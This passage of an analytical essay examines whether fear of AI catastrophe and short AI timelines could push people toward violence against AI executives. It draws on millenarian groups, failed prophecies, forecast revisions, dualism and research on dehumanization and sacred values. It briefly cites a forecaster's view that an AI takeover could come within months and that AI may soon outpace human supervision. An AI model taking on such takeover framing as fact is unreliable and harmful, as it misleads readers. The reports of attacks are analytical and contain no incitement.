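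Lubrano agrees that companies should assess threats and protect their staff, and writes that inaction would let extremist views spread. He and the people who want firm action disagree mainly about what counts as a credible threat. A man who says he has a rifle and names a target has given police something specific to investigate, unlike someone who complains about an electricity bill. Writing about the Indianapolis shooting, Abrams (2026) notes in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* that many of the councillor's constituents spoke out against the data centre, but only one person turned to violence.

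*Beyond Misuse* suggests that as executives become better protected, attackers may turn to unguarded researchers or local politicians. This is a reason to protect those people as well as executives.

The spiral will probably be weaker for people who fear AI catastrophe than it was for the Branch Davidians. Koresh had prophesied an attack by the state, so the ATF raid seemed to prove him right about everything else. A police file on a protester provides no evidence that AI will kill everyone, though it could convince the protester that the government has sided with the companies. Most of the known police documents also concern opponents of data centres, many of whom don't fear extinction.

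Surveillance of peaceful groups could do more damage by making them less willing to talk to the police. When Stop AI fell out with one of its founders in November 2025, it told the police and warned security staff at AI companies that he might be dangerous. Members of a group who expect the police to treat them as suspects may hesitate to give such a warning.

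## Do deadlines and short AI timelines make believers more dangerous?

Aum Shinrikyo's leader, Shoko Asahara, repeatedly moved his predicted date for Armageddon closer, which left the group less time to prove him right. Forecast dates for advanced AI have recently moved closer too. In November 2026, a well-known group of forecasters concluded that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Some people who fear AI catastrophe may see that as a deadline. Whether it makes any of them more dangerous depends partly on what they expect to happen by then and what they think they can still do about it.

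### Nearness, fixed dates and closing windows

People can feel that the end is near without naming a date. *Single-year change in views of democracy and society*, a US survey, found that 43% of respondents in 2022 and 41% in 2023 agreed at least somewhat that the country's chaos was evidence of the biblical "end times". This feeling could make violence easier, because prison and disgrace matter less to someone who expects no future. It could also lead people to quit their jobs and move somewhere remote, or to stop planning and enjoy the time they have left. But on its own it very rarely leads to violence.

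When a group sets a date for the apocalypse, the period after that date can be more dangerous than the period before it. Beforehand, believers who expect God or aliens to bring about the event usually only have to prepare and wait. Once the date passes and nothing happens, they may have lost their savings and reputations, and their leader has to explain why the prediction failed.

A closing window is the belief that people can still change the outcome, but only until a certain moment. The catastrophe itself could be fifty years away while the last chance to prevent it comes next year. This belief matters little to people who think God has already settled everything, but it gives people who are trying to avert a disaster a reason to act now and to abandon slow methods before faster ones. Once they think the window has closed, the same belief gives them a reason to give up.

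The three can also occur together, as they did for Heaven's Gate, whose members thought their spacecraft was passing with a comet.

### What happened when the dates passed

William Miller, a farmer and Baptist preacher from New York State, calculated from the Book of Daniel that Christ would return in about 1843. When that year passed, his followers settled on 22 October 1844. Tens of thousands of people expected the end that day, and some left their crops in the fields or closed their shops. Mobs attacked some Millerite meetings, but the Millerites stayed peaceful both before and after the failed date, which they came to call the Great Disappointment.

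Many then drifted away. A minority decided that they had the right date but had misunderstood the event, and that Christ had begun a new stage of his work in heaven that day. They later founded the Seventh-day Adventist Church, which now has more than 20 million members. According to the Adventist magazine Spectrum (2017), the journalist Joshua Keating expected the Islamic State to survive its own failed prophecies partly because of this recovery.

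Elizabeth Clare Prophet, the leader of the Church Universal and Triumphant, said that nuclear war might begin in the spring of 1990. Before then, her husband helped to buy guns under a false name, and he later went briefly to prison for it. Members filled the shelters and waited, but they didn't attack anyone.

Before the year 2000, security agencies worried that the date would prompt violence. The FBI's *Project Megiddo*, a report for police chiefs, examined people who thought the world would end that year and were willing to use violence "to bring that end about". The Associated Press's *Y2K Violence Threat Real* (1999) relayed the report's judgment that the threat was "very real". CESNUR's *FBI updates*, a collection of press coverage kept by a research centre on new religions, documents a tense reaction, with a Canadian police raid on the bunker of a man who expected disaster and protests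 by Christian right groups against the FBI's warning.

No apocalyptic group is known to have carried out a deadly attack in the United States to mark the start of 2000, though law enforcement did stop some plots. In December 1999, FBI agents arrested two California militia members who planned to blow up a propane store near Sacramento, and customs officers caught an al-Qaeda trainee bringing explosives into the country to bomb Los Angeles airport. The al-Qaeda plot was timed to the new year but had nothing to do with a belief that the world would end then.

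The lack of violence could mean that the FBI had exaggerated the danger or that its warning had helped. Vigilance may explain why some armed plotters failed, but it's a poor explanation for why millions of others who attached religious meaning to the year did nothing violent.

The worst violence connected with the date happened in Uganda eleven weeks later. The Movement for the Restoration of the Ten Commandments of God was a breakaway Catholic group whose members gave up their property, lived communally and often kept silent. Its leaders taught that the world would end at the end of 1999. On 17 March 2000, several hundred members, many of them children, died in a fire in Kanungu, in a building with its doors and windows sealed. Police then found pits full of bodies at the group's other properties and put the total death toll at nearly 800.

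In the usual account, members demanded their property back when the world didn't end, and the leaders killed them. The anthropologist Richard Vokes argues instead that many of the people in the pits had died earlier, of disease. If he is right, the failed date explains fewer of the deaths, but the fire would still need an explanation.

Most Millerites had never left their farms and towns, so they could resume their ordinary lives after the date failed. Members in Uganda had given the group everything they owned and depended on the leaders who had misled them. Prophet's followers were between these extremes, and many left. These few cases suggest that a failed date is most dangerous when believers can't easily leave and leaders have too much to lose by letting them go.

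### *When Prophecy Fails* and its critics

*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, is the best-known account of what believers do when a predicted date passes uneventfully. The three psychologists and several paid observers joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife who believed that aliens sent her messages. According to the messages, a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954, and flying saucers would rescue her followers first. No saucer came, and early that morning Martin announced that, according to a new message, God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light.

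The psychologists had predicted that believers would keep their faith and try harder to win converts if they met five conditions. They had to hold the belief deeply, have made sacrifices for it that were hard to undo, and have fellow believers to support them. The belief had to be specific enough for events to refute, and the believers had to recognize that this had happened. People in this position suffer what Festinger called cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding thoughts that conflict. Giving up the belief would end the discomfort but make their sacrifices pointless, while each new convert would make the belief feel more plausible. The book claimed that Martin's group behaved as predicted, avoiding publicity before the date and seeking it afterwards.

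In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Kelly (2025) used Festinger's newly unsealed papers to argue that this story is largely false and that the psychologists knew it. Martin's group had been recruiting for months. Her chief follower, the physician Charles Laughead, had written to more than fifty editors and publishers, and the group planned a book. Kelly also found that the psychologists described similar events differently. When a salesman of cemetery plots called in early December, members spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to him, yet the psychologists' book presented this period as one of little recruitment. On 18 December, members spent an hour and a half doing the same with an Air Force sergeant, and the book used this to illustrate how hard the group was trying to win converts.

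The researchers also influenced the events they were studying. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* notes that they and their observers made up a third of the group. Martin treated Riecken as a spiritual authority, "Brother Henry". On the night itself, Riecken mocked Martin's first attempt to explain the failure, walked out, and told Laughead he was losing his faith. Laughead replied with a speech that included "I can't afford to doubt", which Riecken took as confirmation of the theory. Riecken then went back inside and said his doubts had gone. Martin wrote down the message about the cancelled flood only after he did so.

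Kelly's evidence about the interference is strong enough to make the case nearly useless as a test of Festinger's theory. His claim that the believers abandoned their prophecy is less certain. The group did break up, and none of the two dozen volumes of Martin's later teachings defends the prediction. But when a UFO magazine interviewed them, Martin said she had never really expected to be picked up physically, and Laughead suggested that perhaps their spirits had been lifted up. Kelly counts these remarks as retreats, but they could just as well be attempts to rescue the prophecy by reinterpreting it. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs after the failure, and that the study's flaws don't invalidate the idea of cognitive dissonance.

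In a 1962 paper, Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden looked for the same effect in a Pentecostal group that had spent 42 days in shelters waiting for a nuclear attack. They reported that the members came out with their faith intact but did not rush to recruit others. Kelly nonetheless lists the study among those that found neither lasting conviction nor a rush to recruit.

The sociologist Dawson (2017), in *The Failure of Prophecy and the Future of IS*, reviewed several decades of such research and concluded that most groups survive a failed prophecy, at least at first. They call it a test of faith, blame a human error in the calculation, blame someone else, or say that the event took place on a spiritual plane. Dawson thinks four things determine whether the explanation works:

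- how used members are to prophecy and its disappointments
- how much they have given up to prepare
- how quickly and fully the leaders respond
- how much members support one another

Dawson names only a few groups that fell apart. They include an earlier body of Davidians at Waco, which broke up after a prophecy for 1959 failed, and "perhaps" the Church Universal and Triumphant. Dawson argues that in both cases the leader failed to give scattered members a convincing explanation in time.

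Kelly's *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that groups most often die after a failed prophecy. Kelly argues that researchers notice the groups that survive and miss those that vanish. An influential 1985 review cited five cases of survival, but according to Kelly two of those groups disintegrated immediately, a third lost many members, and nobody can verify what happened to a fourth. His criticism of the sample is convincing, but his own case studies also leave out groups that vanished before any researcher noticed them, so nobody knows the true survival rate.

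This dispute is about whether groups survive, not whether they become violent. The Adventists survived and stayed peaceful, while the movement in Uganda ended in hundreds of deaths. The Islamic State had expected a great final battle at Dabiq, a small town in Syria. When it lost Dabiq in October 2016, it said in its newsletter that this wasn't the promised battle, because earlier prophecies hadn't yet come true. The group killed people both before and after it gave this explanation.

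### What an AI timeline says

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a given level of capability, usually stated as a probability over dates. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) is the November forecast from the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. It covers two milestones. The first is the point at which an AI company would rather keep its automated researchers and lose all its human ones than employ the world's best human researchers with no AI. All of the forecasters now think this will probably happen in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. The second is AI that beats top human experts at virtually every task, which they give a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

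Their main reason was a study of Anthropic by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that METR spent 11 weeks on the study and estimated that scores for the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Under other assumptions, the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. That share of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which matches Lifland and colleagues' estimate that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of so large an effect by November had been under 4% in even their most aggressive model.

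They had revised their forecasts many times before, in both directions. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the history for two of the forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. These are their median dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning the dates by which they thought it had an even chance of arriving. Kokotajlo's 2018 figure is a rough inference from another forecast.

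| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | no record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Three months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought the dates closer again, moving Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

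Unlike Asahara, the AI forecasters admit they can be wrong. They publish their probabilities beforehand so others can check them, and in November they listed possible reasons why their model had failed. The new forecast may still be wrong, but they are treating it as something that evidence can change.

Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed AI experts, the public, and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as affordable, commercially available AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and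 a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave 2047. Because these dates assume AGI arrives before 2100, the experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 was about 40%, half of the 80%.

The panel answered six months before METR's study, and one of its shorter-range forecasts already looked too slow. The experts thought that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. A model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. The panel could still be right about 2050, but someone who worries about 2027 has a reason to give the panel's dates less weight.

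### From a probability to a date

Newspapers have often turned these probabilities into a countdown. The AI Futures Project complained about a Daily Mirror headline on "exactly how long is left until terrifying end of humanity". The Guardian reported that a leading expert had delayed the timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity. The forecasters said the Guardian had compared the year they once thought most likely with a different kind of figure from a new model. The most likely year and the median can be far apart. For example, someone could give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still have a median of 2030.

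These headlines also equate the arrival of powerful AI with extinction, leaving out the chance that people survive it. Someone who thinks powerful AI has a 50% chance of arriving before 2028, and a 20% chance of killing everyone if it does, puts the chance of extinction from AI that arrives by then at 10%.

The forecasters share some of the blame. They called their scenario *AI 2027* although they had never been confident of that year, and they subtitled the November update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Press coverage of the update was sometimes more careful. The headline on *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), an article on the news site Defense One, said that superintelligent AI "may" arrive as soon as next year.

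Most people don't seem to believe in a short deadline. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median member of the public expected AI to reliably complete eight-hour software tasks in 2037, seven years later than the median expert. But the people most likely to treat a forecast as a deadline are the few who follow the subject closely, and we can't learn much about them from a survey of the general public.

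### Does a shorter forecast work like a deadline?

Unlike the dates the Millerites set, an AI timeline can't be proved wrong on a single day. If 2027 passes without the expected AI, forecasters can move the probability to later years, as they have done before. Believers won't all wait together for one night, and no prophet will have to explain the next morning why nothing happened. The risk instead is that someone keeps moving the date and never asks whether the underlying argument was mistaken.

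The idea of a closing window applies much better to AI. Lifland and colleagues write that if their forecast is right, it is "incredibly urgent" to pause or slow frontier AI development, because companies aren't on track to align such systems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months and also wants a pause. The window they describe closes before any catastrophe, when AI begins to improve itself faster than people can supervise it. A reader who accepts this may decide that a law that takes three years to pass is useless.

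The same forecasts also give that reader a reason to keep using lawful methods. They are based on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows development, so a pause would move the date, whereas the Millerites could do nothing to move theirs. The forecasters are calling for an industry-wide pause and an international agreement, and neither requires anyone to break the law.

No published study appears to have tested whether shorter AI timelines make people more distressed or more willing to break the law. Billet and colleagues didn't ask about timelines or law-breaking. 凤凰网 reports that Kokotajlo felt fear, sadness and anger when he shared the November forecast. His distress is understandable, but he is one person, and he responded by publishing his reasons.

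The record of attacks doesn't help much either. The attack on Sam Altman's home took place seven months before the November forecast, so the forecast can't have caused it. In the few weeks since the forecast, no one has emerged who clearly belongs in the earlier count of attackers, but that is too short a time to be reassuring.

Researchers could test this idea by randomly assigning people who already worry about AI to read either the November forecast or the Forecasting Research Institute's, then asking how distressed they feel, whether they think lawful action can still work, and which kinds of protest they would join. A second version could give everyone the same probabilities but show half the participants a headline with a single year, which would show whether the forecast or the headline year has the larger effect.

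## How does fear of a danger become hatred of an enemy?

Before fear can lead to violence against a particular person, someone has to decide that this person is to blame. A frightened reader can't tell whom to attack just from a forecast that powerful AI will arrive in 2027. Scholars of millenarian violence think believers assign blame more easily if they already see the world as a struggle between a wholly good side and a wholly evil one, an outlook called dualism.

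### Two kinds of dualism

Wessinger thinks any belief that salvation will come only through catastrophe is inherently dualistic. Believers see a battle between God and Satan, or between "us and them". She calls this radical dualism, and thinks it often produces the conflict believers expect because they single out particular groups and people as enemies. Jonestown's leaders saw a conflict between communism and capitalism, and Aum's saw one between spirituality and materialism. Persecution can deepen this outlook until it verges on paranoia.

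Most dualists never hurt anyone. Wessinger notes that many of them fight only with prayer, faith and worship. Members of Heaven's Gate, who contrasted earthly life with heavenly life, fought their own human desires and took no revenge on outsiders.

The psychologist Dick Anthony and the sociologist Thomas Robbins described a narrower outlook, which they called exemplary dualism. Exemplary dualists treat present-day political or religious groups as examples of absolute good and evil, and think the struggle between them will decide humanity's fate. A Christian can believe that Satan is at work in the world without thinking that anyone in particular serves him, but an exemplary dualist might say that the Pope, the Soviet Union or the federal government does.

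The two ideas overlap, since Wessinger's radical dualists also name enemies. But exemplary dualism is more useful for studying violence, because researchers who use it look at whether believers have identified cosmic evil with people they could find. Even when they have, many believers only preach against the enemy. For example, many Protestants have called the Pope the Antichrist without attacking a Catholic.

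Wessinger also finds dualism among opponents of millenarian groups, including police officers, reporters and former members. Tim Stoen, a lawyer for Peoples Temple, once saw Jim Jones as the Second Coming. After leaving, he said "Jim is the devil" and campaigned against him.

### From a danger to a target

People who attack others out of fear have usually come to believe four things: that people caused the danger, that they know who those people are, that hurting them is acceptable, and that hurting them would reduce the danger. These beliefs can develop in any order. For example, someone who already hates a group may blame it for each new danger.

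The psychologist Albert Bandura studied how people come to find it acceptable to hurt someone. He called the process moral disengagement, because people keep their moral standards but stop applying them to a particular act. They may say that the act serves a higher cause, describe it in mild words, or compare it with something worse. They may also shift responsibility to a superior or a group, play down the harm, blame the victim, or think of the victim as less than human.

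In a 1975 experiment, Bandura and two colleagues asked students to punish other people's poor decisions with electric shocks, which were not real. Students who overheard an assistant describe those people as animals chose stronger shocks than students who overheard praise for them.

In *The New Dehumanization*, Saunders (2026) recalls the social psychologist Herbert Kelman's similar 1973 account of massacres. Kelman thought three things weaken people's restraint: permission from someone in authority, a routine that turns killing into a job, and dehumanization of the victims. A lone attacker has no commander to give permission and no unit to provide a routine, so probably depends more on believing in the cause and in the victim's guilt.

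The belief that hurting someone would reduce the danger makes an attack look like prevention rather than revenge. This belief is often mistaken, because someone else can usually take over the victim's work.

### How white supremacists built an enemy

Barkun (1989), in *Millenarian Aspects of 'White Supremacist' Movements*, shows how these beliefs can build on one another. In the late nineteenth century, many people felt at the mercy of banks and markets they didn't understand. Antisemites told them that a secret Jewish government controlled these institutions, a lie that the forged *Protocols of the Elders of Zion* spread around the world. Henry Ford's newspaper popularized the lie in the United States in the 1920s. Decades later, groups such as Posse Comitatus told struggling Midwestern farmers that Jewish financiers had ruined them.

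The conspiracy theory gave people someone to blame, and Christian Identity preachers turned that culprit into a cosmic enemy. They taught that white Europeans were the true Israelites and that Jews descended from Cain, whom they called the son of Eve and Satan. People who believed this could not see any Jew as innocent or bargain with Jews as a group. They also took evidence against the conspiracy as proof that it was well hidden, so no evidence could clear the people they accused.

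Identity grew out of British Israelism, a Victorian movement that also claimed the British were descended from the lost tribes of Israel. Many British Israelites expected war, turmoil and Armageddon, much as Identity believers did. But they counted Jews as fellow Israelites, stayed in ordinary churches and supported the British Empire. Barkun finds them no more racist than the society around them, though that society took white superiority for granted. The comparison suggests that the demonized enemy mattered more than the expected catastrophe. It can't isolate the enemy's effect, because British Israelites also approved of their government and didn't form armed groups.

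Identity believers in the 1980s thought that Jews controlled the US government, which made reform look hopeless. Some withdrew to armed settlements, while a small group called The Order chose to fight. In 1983 and 1984 its members stole more than $4 million from banks and armoured cars, bombed a synagogue and murdered Alan Berg, a Jewish radio host in Denver. Killing Berg could not have brought down the government, because he had no power over it. Once people see a whole group as evil, they may attack any member of it, whether or not the attack serves their plan.

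Barkun cites an estimate that white supremacist groups had between 2,000 and 5,000 active members in 1985. The Order had a few dozen members at most, so nearly everyone active in the movement took no part in The Order's crimes. Other Americans who expected Armageddon, such as the preachers Jerry Falwell and Pat Robertson, went into electoral politics and supported Israel. Barkun's account therefore explains whom The Order attacked better than it explains why its members became killers when thousands of others with the same beliefs did not.

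### Harm without an author

Conspiracy theories appeal to people who have suffered harm and can't see who caused it. Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a terrorism researcher who wrote about AI for West Point's Combating Terrorism Center in 2026, thinks AI will produce more harm of this kind. An algorithm may reject a benefits claim because of choices its designers made months earlier, when they knew nothing about the claimant. A company may replace a worker with software although no manager singled that worker out.

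Veilleux-Lepage uses the term "accountability gap" for cases where AI does serious harm but no one person clearly made the decision that caused it. On this account, people still look for someone to blame, and may turn on visible targets such as executives, researchers, local officials and data centres.

In 2020, false theories linked 5G networks to COVID-19, and people in Britain destroyed about 90 phone masts. The attackers probably believed that the masts were making people ill. If so, they thought they were attacking the cause itself and were not settling for a substitute, even though the masts were easy to find and no one had ordered the pandemic.

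Other cases fit less well. The Indianapolis councillor had publicly backed a data centre less than a week before the shooting at his home, so his part in the decision was clear. In 1811 the Luddites, English textile workers who were losing their livelihoods, destroyed nearly a thousand knitting frames in three months. They often knew who owned the frames, which suggests people attack visible machinery even when they can identify the person responsible.

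Attacks are also weak evidence for the theory, because almost any attack would seem to confirm it. Veilleux-Lepage notes that researchers have long considered a named target one of the main things that turn discontent into action. Under the theory, the lack of a clear culprit also makes violence more likely. Researchers could test this by comparing people who suffered the same harm, some from a named official and some from an algorithm, and asking whom they blamed and what they thought was justified. Veilleux-Lepage presents the idea as a framework for such research and doesn't claim to have tested it.

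Whether anyone listens to a complaint may matter more than whether anyone can be identified as its cause. *Fueling the fire* (2026) surveyed 1,713 US adults around the 2024 presidential election. Dolan (2026), in *Political anger fuels support for violence mainly when voters feel ignored*, reports that intense anger tended to increase support for undemocratic practices only among people who felt that politicians ignored them. The survey wasn't about AI, but it suggests that a working appeals process might calm someone rejected by an algorithm, even if nobody could say who was at fault.

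The accountability gap is least helpful for explaining fear of extinction. Veilleux-Lepage treats that fear separately because the harm hasn't happened yet. People also generally know who is building advanced AI, since the companies and their leaders are famous.

### Whom people blame for AI

People who fear AI catastrophe often blame competition. Each company worries that less careful rivals will overtake it if it slows down, and governments worry about each other in the same way. This explanation doesn't require anyone to be wicked, and it supports rules that bind every company at once.

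The best evidence on how prominent people argue about the danger comes from *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), a study that used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between April 2018 and March 2026. The sample included 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 of them pessimistic and 87 optimistic. When optimists and pessimists disagreed, about two-thirds of the underlying disagreements were about causes or forecasts, and only 11% were about values. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, disagree about whether people can control advanced AI, but both treat human extinction as unacceptable.

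That is far from dualism, in which the other side wants evil. The pessimists' most common argument, which 12 speakers made, was that a highly capable AI would pursue goals that left no room for humans. Others said that technology was developing faster than people could oversee it. Seven speakers, however, warned that a few companies or governments could use AI to control everyone else. They were blaming people, though more a type of actor than named individuals.

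These results probably make the debate look calmer than it is. Podcast guests expect a long, polite conversation, and the language models summarized their statements before analysing them, which would remove most insults. Koçak and colleagues also warn that disagreements about forecasts could harden into conflicts over identity and values.

Blaming a system doesn't rule out violence either. Ted Kaczynski, known as the Unabomber, argued that the industrial-technological system was beyond human control, as GNET recounts. Yet between 1978 and 1995 his bombs killed three people and injured 23. His targets included computer scientists, a geneticist and an airline executive, whom he treated as representatives of the system.

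Some people make a harsher accusation, that particular executives are knowingly gambling with everyone's lives, and some of them call those executives killers. The accusation has some basis, since the company heads who signed the 2023 statement on extinction kept building AI, which critics can reasonably call reckless. But calling them killers treats a disputed risk as a murder already under way, which can make an attack look like defence of others. Ellis and colleagues report that the man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home, who allegedly carried a list of AI executives, had a manifesto that called for killing AI chief executives and investors.

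People who doubt that AI will cause extinction often blame the same executives for exaggerating the danger rather than for endangering humanity. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) describes anxiety about AI as an unusual moral panic, meaning public outrage far out of proportion to the harm. A typical moral panic targets a group that seems to threaten social norms, but in this case, according to the paper, the industry's own leaders are stirring up alarm about their products.

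Refusing to name anyone would also be a mistake. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) cites a warning by Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio that debates about AI risk can confuse the autonomy of machines with that of the people behind them. Voters and courts can't hold a company to account if nobody may say who runs it. Accusing someone over a decision they could still change is less dangerous than calling them evil, which leaves nothing to argue about.

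*Method, Mind, and Morality* notes that research on how large numbers of people talk about AI is still limited. No published content analysis appears to have counted how often people who fear AI catastrophe call executives evil or murderers, so nobody knows whether such language is common or increasing.

### Does demonizing language raise support for violence?

Research on dehumanization provides the most evidence. In *'The ascent of man'*, Kteily, Bruneau and colleagues (2015) measured dehumanization by asking people to place groups on a scale from an ape-like ancestor to a modern human. Open dehumanization rose sharply after the Boston Marathon bombing and after the murder of a soldier in Woolwich, London. It also strongly predicted support for torture and violent retaliation. So violence can cause dehumanization as well as result from it.

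Weaker groups also dehumanize stronger ones. Emile Bruneau and Nour Kteily found in *The Enemy as Animal* that Israelis and Palestinians dehumanized each other to a similar degree during the 2014 war in Gaza.

Landry, Ghezae and colleagues (2025), in *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization*, asked whether dehumanization is just another way of expressing dislike. They pooled 120 existing studies, with 128,022 participants in total, then surveyed 3,773 people across four violent conflicts. People often meant their dehumanizing answers literally, and dehumanization predicted support for violence independently of dislike. An experiment with 753 Americans found that dehumanization can also cause greater support for violence.

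Other hostile attitudes are associated with support for violence. PsyPost's *New study finds strong links between prejudice and support for political violence* describes a University of California, Davis survey in which the most prejudiced respondents were more likely to say that political violence was justified and that they would take part in it. But the survey didn't show that their prejudice came before their support for violence.

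The effect of hearing hostile words, as distinct from holding hostile beliefs, seems to depend on the listener. In survey experiments published in 2014, the political scientist Nathan Kalmoe found that mildly violent metaphors, such as a politician's promise to "fight", increased support for political violence among people with aggressive personalities. A slogan could therefore affect the few people most likely to act on it even if it leaves most of a crowd unmoved.

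These findings apply only partly to AI, because most of the research is about nations, religions and ethnic groups, not a few powerful individuals. Saunders also notes that threatening people, calling them evil and treating them as less than human are different things, though they often occur together. He cites the psychologist Nick Haslam, who distinguishes treating people as animals from treating them as cold, interchangeable machines. Calling technology executives unfeeling robots would be an example of the second.

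Calling AI executives murderers may not dehumanize them, since only a human being can be guilty of murder. In five experiments published in 2017, Tage Rai, Piercarlo Valdesolo and Jesse Graham found that dehumanizing victims made people more willing to hurt them for practical gain, such as money, but not to punish them for a moral wrong. Thinking of an executive as a machine might therefore make it easier to attack them to delay AI, but someone who wants to punish a murderer doesn't need to think that way. Campaigners who avoid dehumanizing insults but still call executives murderers would not reduce the desire to punish them.

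## Does certainty or devotion to a sacred cause make people willing to kill and die?

Many people think an executive or a politician deserves punishment, but very few would give up their freedom or their life to inflict it. Some psychologists think a few people are willing because of devotion, either to a value they refuse to trade away or to a group that feels like part of who they are. Others study certainty, and disagree about whether having it or lacking it makes people dangerous.

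### Sacred values

A sacred value is one that its holder refuses to trade for money or other material gain. Researchers identify sacred values by asking people whether they would ever accept such a trade. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) put such questions to 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students (half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad). All the participants opposed compromise on the main issues in the conflict. The researchers called participants absolutists if they ruled out a compromise no matter how much it would benefit their people. By that test, 46% of the settlers were absolutists about land, and more than 80% of the refugees were absolutists about their right to return.

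Each participant then read one version of a hypothetical peace deal. In the basic version for settlers, Israel gave up 99% of the West Bank. Another version added a billion dollars a year from the United States for a hundred years. In a third, the Palestinians gave up their claim to return, which was sacred to them.

The money or other benefit reduced anger and support for violence among people who merely had a strong preference, as an economist would expect, but increased both among absolutists. A symbolic concession by the other side calmed the absolutists, even though it didn't make them think the deal was more likely to work. Among absolutist refugees, such a concession nearly halved the odds of feeling joy at news of a suicide attack.

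The experiments show what angers people with sacred values, but not which of them would kill. The deals were hypothetical, and settlers and refugees predicted how much violence their own side would support, not what they would do themselves.

### Identity fusion

Identity fusion is a felt oneness between the self and a group or cause. According to *Comprehensive Identity Fusion Theory* (Swann et al., 2024), the psychologists William Swann and Ángel Gómez began developing the idea in 2005 while trying to understand the September 2001 attacks and the 2004 Madrid train bombings. In the simplest measure, people choose among pairs of circles, one for the self and one for the group, that overlap to different degrees. They count as fused if they choose the pair in which the self is completely inside the group. In a longer questionnaire, they rate how strongly they agree with statements such as "My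 group is me". In theory, fused people keep a strong sense of themselves as individuals but take whatever happens to the group personally.

Swann et al. (2010), in *Dying and killing*, tested the idea with the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whether to sacrifice one person to save several others from a runaway trolley. The participants were Spaniards, of whom about 38% were fused with Spain. In each version they could choose to die themselves:

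| What the participant would die for | Participants | Fused people who chose it | Others who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| To save five Spaniards | 62 | 75% | 24% |
| To save five Europeans, when killing one Spaniard would also save them | 207 | 63% | 24% |
| To save five Europeans, when they could save five Americans instead | 66 | 88% | 10% |
| To kill five terrorists, after pushing aside a Spaniard about to do the same | 171 | 63% | 4% |

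No participant chose to die for the Americans. A standard measure of how strongly participants identified with Spain predicted none of the answers once the researchers took fusion into account.

The last version is the closest to terrorism. The terrorists would have died whatever the participant did, so Swann et al. conclude that fused people wanted to take part in the killing themselves. But pushing the other Spaniard aside also saves his life, and some participants may have chosen it for that reason. This explanation fits later work by Swann et al. (2014), who argue from seven more investigations that fused people react emotionally when fellow group members are in danger, while the first impulse of weakly fused people is to save themselves.

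### Fighters in Iraq

*The devoted actor's will to fight* (Gómez et al., 2017) combined the two ideas. It defines a "devoted actor" as someone who holds a sacred value and is fused with a group that shares it. In February and March 2016, the researchers interviewed 56 men who had fought the Islamic State at Kudilah, in northern Iraq: 19 Kurdish Peshmerga, 17 Kurds in the Iraqi army and 20 Sunni Arab militiamen. They asked each man which of five things he would do to defend a sacred value: die, let his family suffer, kill civilians, carry out a suicide attack, or torture women and children. On average, the Peshmerga said they would do 2.6 of the five, the army Kurds 1.8 and the militiamen 1.7.

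When the researchers made the fighters choose between their families and their sacred values, 59% put at least one value first, and these men were willing to do more for their values than the other fighters. In a similar online study of 545 Spaniards, more than three-quarters of those who faced the choice put family first. The fighters' willingness also rose the more they thought their side surpassed the Islamic State in conviction and courage, but their opinion of its weapons and numbers made no reliable difference.

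This study comes closer to real behaviour than the trolley experiments. More than half the fighters had battle wounds, and the wounded men said they would sacrifice more than the unwounded men said they would. But a wound depends partly on luck, and it may deepen a man's commitment as well as result from it. All 56 men were devoted actors, so the researchers could not compare them with less devoted fighters. The researchers also interviewed captured Islamic State fighters, but too few for statistical analysis. The figures therefore describe only soldiers resisting the Islamic State, a cause most people would call legitimate.

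The researchers tested the combination of fusion and sacred values more carefully online. Among 816 Spaniards, willingness to make sacrifices for democracy was highest in people who were fused with Spain, held democracy sacred and had just read a reminder of the Madrid bombings. But this particular combination explained only about 2% of the variation in their answers.

### How strong is the link with violence?

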